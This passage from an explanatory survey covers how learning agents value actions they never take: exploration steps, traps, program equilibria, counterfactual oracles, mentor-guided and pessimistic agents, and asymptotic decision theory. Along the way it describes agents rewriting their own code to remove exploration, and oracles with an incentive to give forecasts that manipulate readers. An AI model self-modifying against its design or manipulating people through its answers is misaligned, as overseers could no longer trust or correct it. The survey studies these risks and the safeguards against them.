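(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

and the agent does better never to try again. If the action does start paying at step 200, the agent misses out forever. According to Leike, Laurent Orseau proved that every Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments faces some environment in which it permanently falls short in this way. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". Cohen and colleagues regard such behaviour as reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

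The possibility of a trap makes the agent even more cautious. Suppose an untried action leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability p. If failure means only one step without reward, the agent should try the action when p + 0.45(1 - p) exceeds 0.5, or when p is above about 9%. If failure means a reward of 0 forever, p has to exceed 50%. An epsilon-greedy agent explores the action equally often in both cases.

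How long a Bayesian agent explores depends on its beliefs. Aslanides ran two such agents in a small maze with a single source of reward. One agent's model allowed for only one source, so the agent stopped exploring once it found the reward. The other treated every square as a separate possible source, so it kept exploring and earned less.

Too much caution can also increase an agent's losses. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) considers an agent that chooses between a safe action that reveals nothing and an exploratory action that reveals which of two environments it is in. If the agent always judges actions by the pessimistic end of its beliefs, it may keep choosing the safe action forever. Its loss then grows in proportion to time, as it does with a fixed ε.

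In some problems, neither caution nor exploration is good enough. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit for a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. When every situation is too different from those the learner knows, it cannot safely find out when committing is better than abstaining. Plaut proves that no method can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time.

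It may be a mistake to expect an agent to avoid every trap. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* imagined a choice between action A, which leads to heaven with probability 70% and hell with probability 30%, and action B, which leads to each with probability 50%. The agent should take A. But if the outcome is fixed but unknown, A is a trap in 30% of the possible worlds, and an agent that takes it there fails by the standard of regret. The commenter concluded that designers should aim for an agent that acts optimally given the designers' own beliefs, since no agent can handle all traps.

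### What each device costs

A tremble in a theorist's model harms no one, because nobody has to make the mistake. But when the theorist lets the probability of a tremble shrink to zero, the expected loss from real mistakes also drops out of the calculation. Suppose a path along a cliff is worth 10, an inland path is worth 9, and a slip on the cliff loses 1,000,000. The cliff path is better whenever the chance of a slip is below about one in a million, so it is the better choice in the limit. For an agent that explores by stepping sideways 1% of the time, the cliff path is worth about -10,000.

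The chicken rule is also harmless as long as the agent's theory is sound, because the rule is never triggered. An inconsistent theory proves that the agent will avoid every action, so the agent takes whichever action its program checks first, which could be fatal. A designer who can recognise a fatal action should therefore at least make sure the program doesn't check it first.

When the rule has a positive threshold, as it does for agents that use logical inductors, the agent actually takes the actions it disfavours. If it explores a fatal action in about 1% of rounds, it survives about 100 rounds on average. Actual exploration is the only one of the three devices that lets an agent learn something its model of the world doesn't already imply. It is also the only one that exposes an agent with a sound theory to the trap.

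### Would an agent remove its own exploration step?

An agent might notice this loss and delete the exploration step from its program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in enough ways could in principle change its own source code. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that agents would use this ability to remove the step. AIXI, for example, already explores whenever it expects exploring to be worthwhile, so it expects any additional exploration to make it worse off.

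An agent can have the same reason to remove the exploration step whether or not it still needs to explore. With ε at 0.1, the learner with two bills takes the one it values less in 5% of rounds. If it knows what both bills are worth, exploring loses it an average of 0.05 × (10 - 5) = 0.25 dollars per round. If it wrongly believes that the 10 is worth nothing, it expects to lose 0.05 × (5 - 0) = 0.25 dollars per round. Both learners would save 25 cents per round by their own estimates if they removed the step, but the second would then take the 5 forever.

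The second learner might not need a random step if it had some doubt. Suppose it thought the bill had a 10% chance of being worth 10 dollars and a 90% chance of being worthless. Trying it once would cost 4 dollars on average and gain an average of 50 cents in every later round, so with more than eight rounds left after the try, the learner would take the 10 on purpose. The random step is most useful to an agent without such doubt, and that agent sees no reason to keep it. *Musings on Exploration* accepts that exploration steps solve this problem for an AIXI with a bad prior, but favors having the agent ask a human for help early on.

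A commenter on the post doubted that agents would remove the exploration step, since an agent that recognises exploration is useful has a reason to keep exploring. Whether it keeps the step depends on when it decides. If the learner decides before its first round, it doesn't yet know which bill it will take first. Without exploration, it has an even chance of getting stuck on the $5 bill, so it can expect $7.50 per round. With exploration, it can expect an average of about $9.70 per round over 1,000 rounds. It would keep the step if those were its only options, but a plan to try each bill once would be better.

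The commenter argued similarly for the chicken rule. An agent considering whether to delete the rule could see that it would then be unable to reason about the actions it doesn't take. How well the agent can reason when it finds no proof of its own action depends on what it would do if it found one. The agent therefore benefits from committing to act strangely in a situation that never arises, though it can't prove that the situation won't arise.

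It is unclear whether the argument for the chicken rule also applies to exploration. A property "tiles" if an agent would preserve it when changing itself or building a successor. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which this happens for agents that maximise expected utility, in several versions of updateless decision theory. The commenter saw the chicken rule and exploration as closely analogous on current understanding, but thought the answers for the two could turn out very different. The commenter's reason was that Löb's theorem shapes the results about purely logical agents and doesn't carry over to probability thresholds such as 95%.

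## Can the missing values be had with less risk?

An epsilon-greedy agent takes random actions in the real world, whatever the stakes, which is how it ends up in traps. To learn about untaken actions more safely, the agent can randomise only where a random move does little damage, explore only when it has something to learn, leave the exploring to someone who knows the dangers, assume the worst, or practise in a simulation. Each method replaces some of the agent's own trials with an assumption.

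### Random moves inside a simulation

Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. Each either takes 1 dollar for its owner or gives the other program's owner 3 dollars. A simple way to reward cooperation is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever produces an answer.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop with a small random step. The program cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent acts against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, let s be the average number of simulations. With probability 1 - ε there is one simulation, which leads to s more on average, so

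s = (1 - ε)(1 + s), which gives s = (1 - ε)/ε

With ε at 0.01, the programs run 99 simulations on average. The chain of simulations ends with probability 1, and the last program cooperates. Every program before it copies the move of the program it simulated, so both owners get 3 dollars.

An opponent that cooperates with probability p earns an average of

(1 - p) + 3[ε + (1 - ε)p]

which increases with p as long as ε is below 2/3. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating. One that always defects gets 1.03 dollars when ε is 0.01, and Oesterheld's program loses an average of only 1 cent by occasionally cooperating with it. The randomness is nearly harmless because the designer chooses which action it produces, and because most of the random moves occur in simulations.

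NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to, lacks this property. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. If NicerBot adds one percentage point, an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time already gets full cooperation, and can gain the extra dollar by defecting the other 1% of the time.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. But the random step in Oesterheld's program can make PrudentBot defect, because PrudentBot also requires its opponent to defect against unconditional defectors. If PrudentBot requires this with at least 99% probability and ε is 0.02, Oesterheld's program fails the requirement, since it defects against them only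 98% of the time. PrudentBot then defects against Oesterheld's program, which defects in return 98% of the time.

With three players, the simulations may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if each program simulates both others with probability 1 - ε, every run starts 2 - 2ε new runs on average. With ε at 0.01 that is 1.98, and the whole process has only about a 1% chance of ending. They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and allows at most that many layers of simulation. It passes shortened lists to the programs it simulates, so they always have fewer layers left.

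Oesterheld's program learns how its opponent responds to the program as it stands, but not what the opponent would do if the program defected. It therefore cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, and gets 3 dollars instead of the 4 it could have had by defecting. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld said that exploiting such an opponent requires knowing whether it would still cooperate if the program defected, which brings back the usual problems of conditioning on something false. A program that moves only once can't test this the way a player in a repeated game could, by defecting once in round 20 and seeing what happens.

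Oesterheld also doubted that exploiting unconditional cooperators is always wise. An opponent's owner could choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that faces the unconditional cooperator might then be in a simulation that the second program is running to test it.

### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. If investors believe its profit forecasts, a high forecast may attract money that makes the forecast come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to choose such forecasts.

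Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, whose answer stays hidden with some small probability. They call this an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. With F for the outcome, o for the answer and E for an erasure, the reward is

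-(F - o)² if E occurs, and 0 otherwise

so the best answer is E(F|E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads it. The oracle can't improve its score by influencing its readers, because it gets the same reward whatever they do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with forecasts for 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. If people read that answer, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts would answer 10.5, because the company would then earn 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones.

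The erasures give the unread answer a positive probability, so its value is defined, and they supply data to correct that value. But the value can still be mismatched, because people use the answer after reading it. The answer is most useful to someone who wants to know what would happen without the forecast, for example to decide whether to prevent that outcome.

Erasures also don't supply data about actions that people never take. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. And people can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this and describe a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast.

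The random step has a drawback here too. With an erasure probability of 1%, the oracle gets one scored answer per 100 questions, and people have to do without that answer. If it was a warning of an epidemic, the loss could be enormous. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. As with trembles, nobody then loses anything, but the model has to predict correctly what happens when nobody reads the answer.

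### Exploring only to learn

An agent can also explore only when it expects to learn something. With two bills of fixed value, such an agent tries each once and then stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe two agents, BayesExp and Inq, that explore according to how much they expect their beliefs to change. Both start with limited uncertainty, so the information they can gain is finite and they explore less and less.

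Expected information is a poor guide to danger. A switch that is equally likely to turn a lamp red or green offers one bit of information, and so does a switch that is equally likely to do nothing or drop the agent into a trap. An agent that chooses only by expected information has no reason to prefer the lamp switch.

Thompson sampling, which acts on randomly drawn hypotheses, has a similar weakness. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and an untried one has a 10% chance of leading to a reward of 1 forever and a 90% chance of leading to 0 forever. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids the untried action. A Thompson sampler takes it whenever it draws the favourable hypothesis. The chance of drawing it stays at 10% because taking the safe action teaches the agent nothing about the untried one. After 20 draws, the agent has tried the action with probability 88% and is stuck at 0 with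 probability 79%. Cohen and colleagues' destruction theorem covers Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq.

A Bayes-optimal planner takes the danger into account, but finding its policy may be much harder. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argued that posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling, can run in polynomial time with a finite set of finite environments, while Bayes-optimal planning can't. The commenter wasn't completely sure of the second claim.

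A Thompson sampler can also fail in the Troll Bridge variant where the troll punishes any crossing the agent didn't rank as its best action. If the agent thinks the bridge is 30% likely to be safe, crossing is worth 3 - 7 = -4, so it ranks staying first. It still crosses in 30% of draws, and the bridge blows up. At 60%, crossing is worth 6 - 4 = 2, so the agent ranks it first, crosses safely and learns that the bridge holds. The result depends on the agent's starting beliefs, as it does for an ordinary learner. A Bayes-optimal planner always takes the action it ranks first, so this troll never punishes it, but a troll that punishes crossings made to gain information could.

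### Asking someone who knows the dangers

If one of two unfamiliar actions leads to a trap, the agent can't work out which one by reasoning alone, but someone else may know. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, then observe what the advisor does and what follows. The advisor must never take an action that permanently loses value, and in every state it must have some minimum chance of taking the best action.

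These conditions guarantee overlap for the best actions and rule it out for fatal ones. If Kosoy's advisor takes the best action with a probability of only 10%, 50 delegations in the same state would still reveal it with a probability of more than 99%, without a fatal mistake.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It repeatedly draws one at random and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, but it checks each action first. If any hypothesis not yet ruled out implies that the advisor would never take the action in that state, the agent delegates. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, action a is safe and b leads to a trap, and in the other the reverse holds. No agent could reliably avoid the trap alone, but an agent that delegates and sees the advisor take a can rule out the world in which a is the trap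 after that single observation.

Kosoy proves that regret and the need for help both stay limited. If the agent cares about roughly the next H steps, the limit on its average regret per step shrinks in proportion to H^(-1/4), and the limit on the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that means an average regret of 0.1 and 10 delegations for a horizon of 10,000 steps, and 0.01 and 100 for a horizon of 100 million. The constants matter, though, because going from 10 hypotheses to 100 makes both limits more than 30 times as large.

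Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments instead of a finite list. It asks its mentor for help more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where traps gave a reward of -30 forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, and it deferred to the mentor in only about 7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe if its mentor is, but it may still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs and generalises badly.

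Whether an agent can safely stop asking for help depends on how regular the mentor's behaviour is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and multiply the payoffs together. This measure is demanding, since a 99.9% chance in each of 5,000 rounds leaves less than a 1% chance overall. They prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible, an agent can also learn it when catastrophes are possible, while asking less and less often.

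*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards and may never see the same state twice. The agent applies what it has learned to similar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Its regret relative to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, even though a trap counts against it in every later step. The regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the average regret after a million steps is about 0.03 per step with one dimension and 0.53 with ten, so the guarantee is weak for states with many dimensions.

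The values an agent learns from a mentor's actions can also differ from what the agent would achieve by taking those actions itself. Suppose a surgeon operates only on the half of patients who look strong, and 95% of them survive, while only 60% of the others would. An agent that can't see what the surgeon sees may expect a survival rate of 95%, but if it operated on everyone, the rate would be 77.5%. Kosoy, as well as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, rule this out by assuming that the agent observes the full state and that the mentor's behaviour depends only on that state.

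### Assuming the worst

Sometimes there is no mentor, only a fixed set of records. A cautious learner can then judge each action by a lower bound instead of its average. For rewards between 0 and 1, one such bound is

average - 1.22/√n

where n is the number of times the action appears in the records. For any one action, the true value is below this bound at most 5% of the time. Suppose one action has an average of 0.60 over 10,000 tries and another has an average of 0.90 over 4 tries. Their lower bounds are 0.59 and 0.29, so the learner picks the first, while a learner that compared averages would pick the second on very thin evidence.

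This rule guarantees that, if every action's true value lies within its margin of its average, the chosen action is worse than any other by at most twice the other action's margin. An alternative with 10,000 tries can be better by at most 0.024, and one with 100 tries by at most 0.24. For an alternative with 4 tries the limit exceeds 1, so the guarantee is of no use. Unlike a rule that requires good records of every action, this one needs them only for the alternative being compared with the chosen action.

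A pessimistic learner gives the lowest possible value to any action with no records. The value is then defined, but it may be wrong, and the learner is too cautious to try the action and find out. If the records only cover taking the 5 dollar bill, the learner values the 10 dollar bill at 0 and takes the 5 forever.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines pessimism with a mentor. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when the mentor seems able to do better, and it always defers if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Like Mentee, it eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and defers less and less often.

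It also has a safety guarantee. For any event E in a broad class, the agent probably never causes E for the first time, even if nobody has told it that E is bad. The proof compares two models:

1. Take the true model of the world, and a copy that is identical until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. As long as E hasn't happened, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the copy's probability relative to the true model's.
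3. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers.
4. Any policy that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

If the agent initially gives the true model probability w and the copy probability cw, the chance that it ever breaks the precedent is at most (1 - β)/(cw). With w at 0.01 and c at 0.1, keeping this bound to 1% requires a β of 0.99999.

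The proof doesn't depend on E being bad, so it also applies when E is "the agent takes the 10 dollar bill". In that case, it shows how the agent can keep a false belief that taking the bill is dangerous. If the mentor has never taken the 10, the agent can't rule out the model in which taking it is disastrous, so it keeps taking the 5. The agent can discard that model after the mentor takes the 10 a single time and nothing terrible happens. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take.

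The agent can still improve on its mentor's choices among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also report that in earlier experiments, extreme pessimism, in which a learner always assumes the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

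Sources disagree about how long false fears last. *Musings on Exploration* argues that they should be rare, because a world where one particular action is disastrous needs an extra law, which makes it more complicated and therefore less probable. The agent can also often find evidence without taking the action it fears. For example, it can learn about the effects of a nuclear arsenal from small tests.

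Under Cohen and Hutter's formula, extra complexity can make a fear improbable enough for the agent to ignore. Suppose β is 0.99999 and the agent gives the true model a probability of 0.5. If each additional bit in a model's description halves its probability, a fear that needs 15 extra bits has a probability of about 0.000015, and the agent still considers it. A fear that needs 20 has a probability of about 0.0000005, and the agent ignores it. The same cut-off applies to real dangers, so raising β protects the agent from more complicated disasters but also preserves more complicated false fears.

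A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* objected that safe evidence doesn't always exist. For example, the only way to survive the heat death of the universe might be to trigger a controlled collapse of the vacuum, and the experiments needed to check whether this is safe might set off an uncontrolled one. The commenter also warned of hypotheses that predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then mislead the agent. Delegation helps in that case because the agent asks for advice at that moment.

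### Simulators and simpler copies

A simulated car can crash without harming anyone, so its designers can use epsilon-exploration freely. The information about untaken actions then comes from whoever built the simulator. If the simulator leaves out ice on the road, the agent learns accurate values for a world without ice, and more simulated driving won't correct them. Kosoy considers this a serious obstacle in tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft, where a simulation may not capture everything that matters.

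An agent can also learn from simulations of simpler agents like itself. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggested that, in the five-and-ten problem, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999. This works if the payoff depends on the action in the same way for both. A predictor may break that condition, for instance if it can foresee the smaller agent's action but not the larger one's.

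Asymptotic decision theory tries to use known functions in place of exploration. The agent has a finite list of embedders, which are possible descriptions of how the payoff depends on the agent. Because an embedder is a function, the agent can insert an action it never takes and estimate the result. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes the procedure:

1. Insert the agent itself into each embedder, and keep the embedders whose predicted payoff matches what the agent actually gets.
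2. For each remaining embedder, estimate the payoff the agent could get by choosing the best policy for it.
3. Pick the embedder that promises the most, and follow the best policy for it.

Suppose an agent that has been taking the 5 considers two embedders. One assigns each bill its face value. The other assigns 5 dollars to the 5 and nothing to the 10. Both match the agent's experience, but the highest value is 10 dollars under the first and only 5 under the second, so the agent uses the first and takes the 10. An estimate that is too low therefore can't keep the agent taking the 5 as long as the correct embedder is on the list. An embedder that assigned 100 dollars to the 5 would fail the first step because the agent has never received that much.

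The theory also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is too weak to foresee exploration, so a learner learns from its exploration steps to take both boxes. An agent using asymptotic decision theory can insert the policy "always take one box" into the correct embedder, where the policy also determines the prediction, and see that it yields a million dollars.

The theory's developers set it aside for a long time because they thought two agents using it would crash into each other in the game of chicken. According to the improved write-up, that argument was wrong because they had confused an agent that considers one embedder with an agent that considers three.

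It also reports that a central theorem in the original paper, that an agent choosing the best policy for an embedder does at least as well as every policy on its list, is false. In the counterexample, a predictor forecasts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts 1,000 dollars in the other one. One box is shiny, which makes it worth 10 dollars to the agent even when empty. The agent takes the shiny box about half the time and earns about 5 dollars per round, because the box it takes never contains the money. At every point, it can calculate that always taking the same box would have earned about 500 dollars per round. Its values for the two fixed policies are correct, but it can't get those payoffs by choosing between the policies, because the predictor responds to the choice.

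A less contrived example is a game in which two players get 1 if they make the same move and nothing otherwise, and the opponent moves with the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" are both worth 1. Under the original theory, the agent mixes equally good policies, so it would choose each one half the time, and the players would match in only half the rounds.

The list of embedders has to be finite, because the agent's optimism fails on an infinite one. Suppose that, for every n, there is an embedder in which the first n presses of a button give electric shocks and every later press gives a reward of 1. After every shock, there is still an embedder in which the next press gives the reward, so the agent never stops pressing. The theory also treats each round separately, so it doesn't deal with traps.

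The improved write-up proposes a weaker claim in place of the false theorem, restricted to "regret-free" embedders, in which the agent wouldn't expect to do better by optimising for a different embedder. The author failed once to prove the claim and twice to disprove it, and suspects that it is false. In one attempted disproof, the agent plays chicken against a copy of itself. One embedder inserts the agent's action for both players, and another inserts it only for the agent, leaving the copy's behaviour unchanged. The two embedders make identical predictions about what actually happens, so experience can't rule out either, but the best action differs between them.
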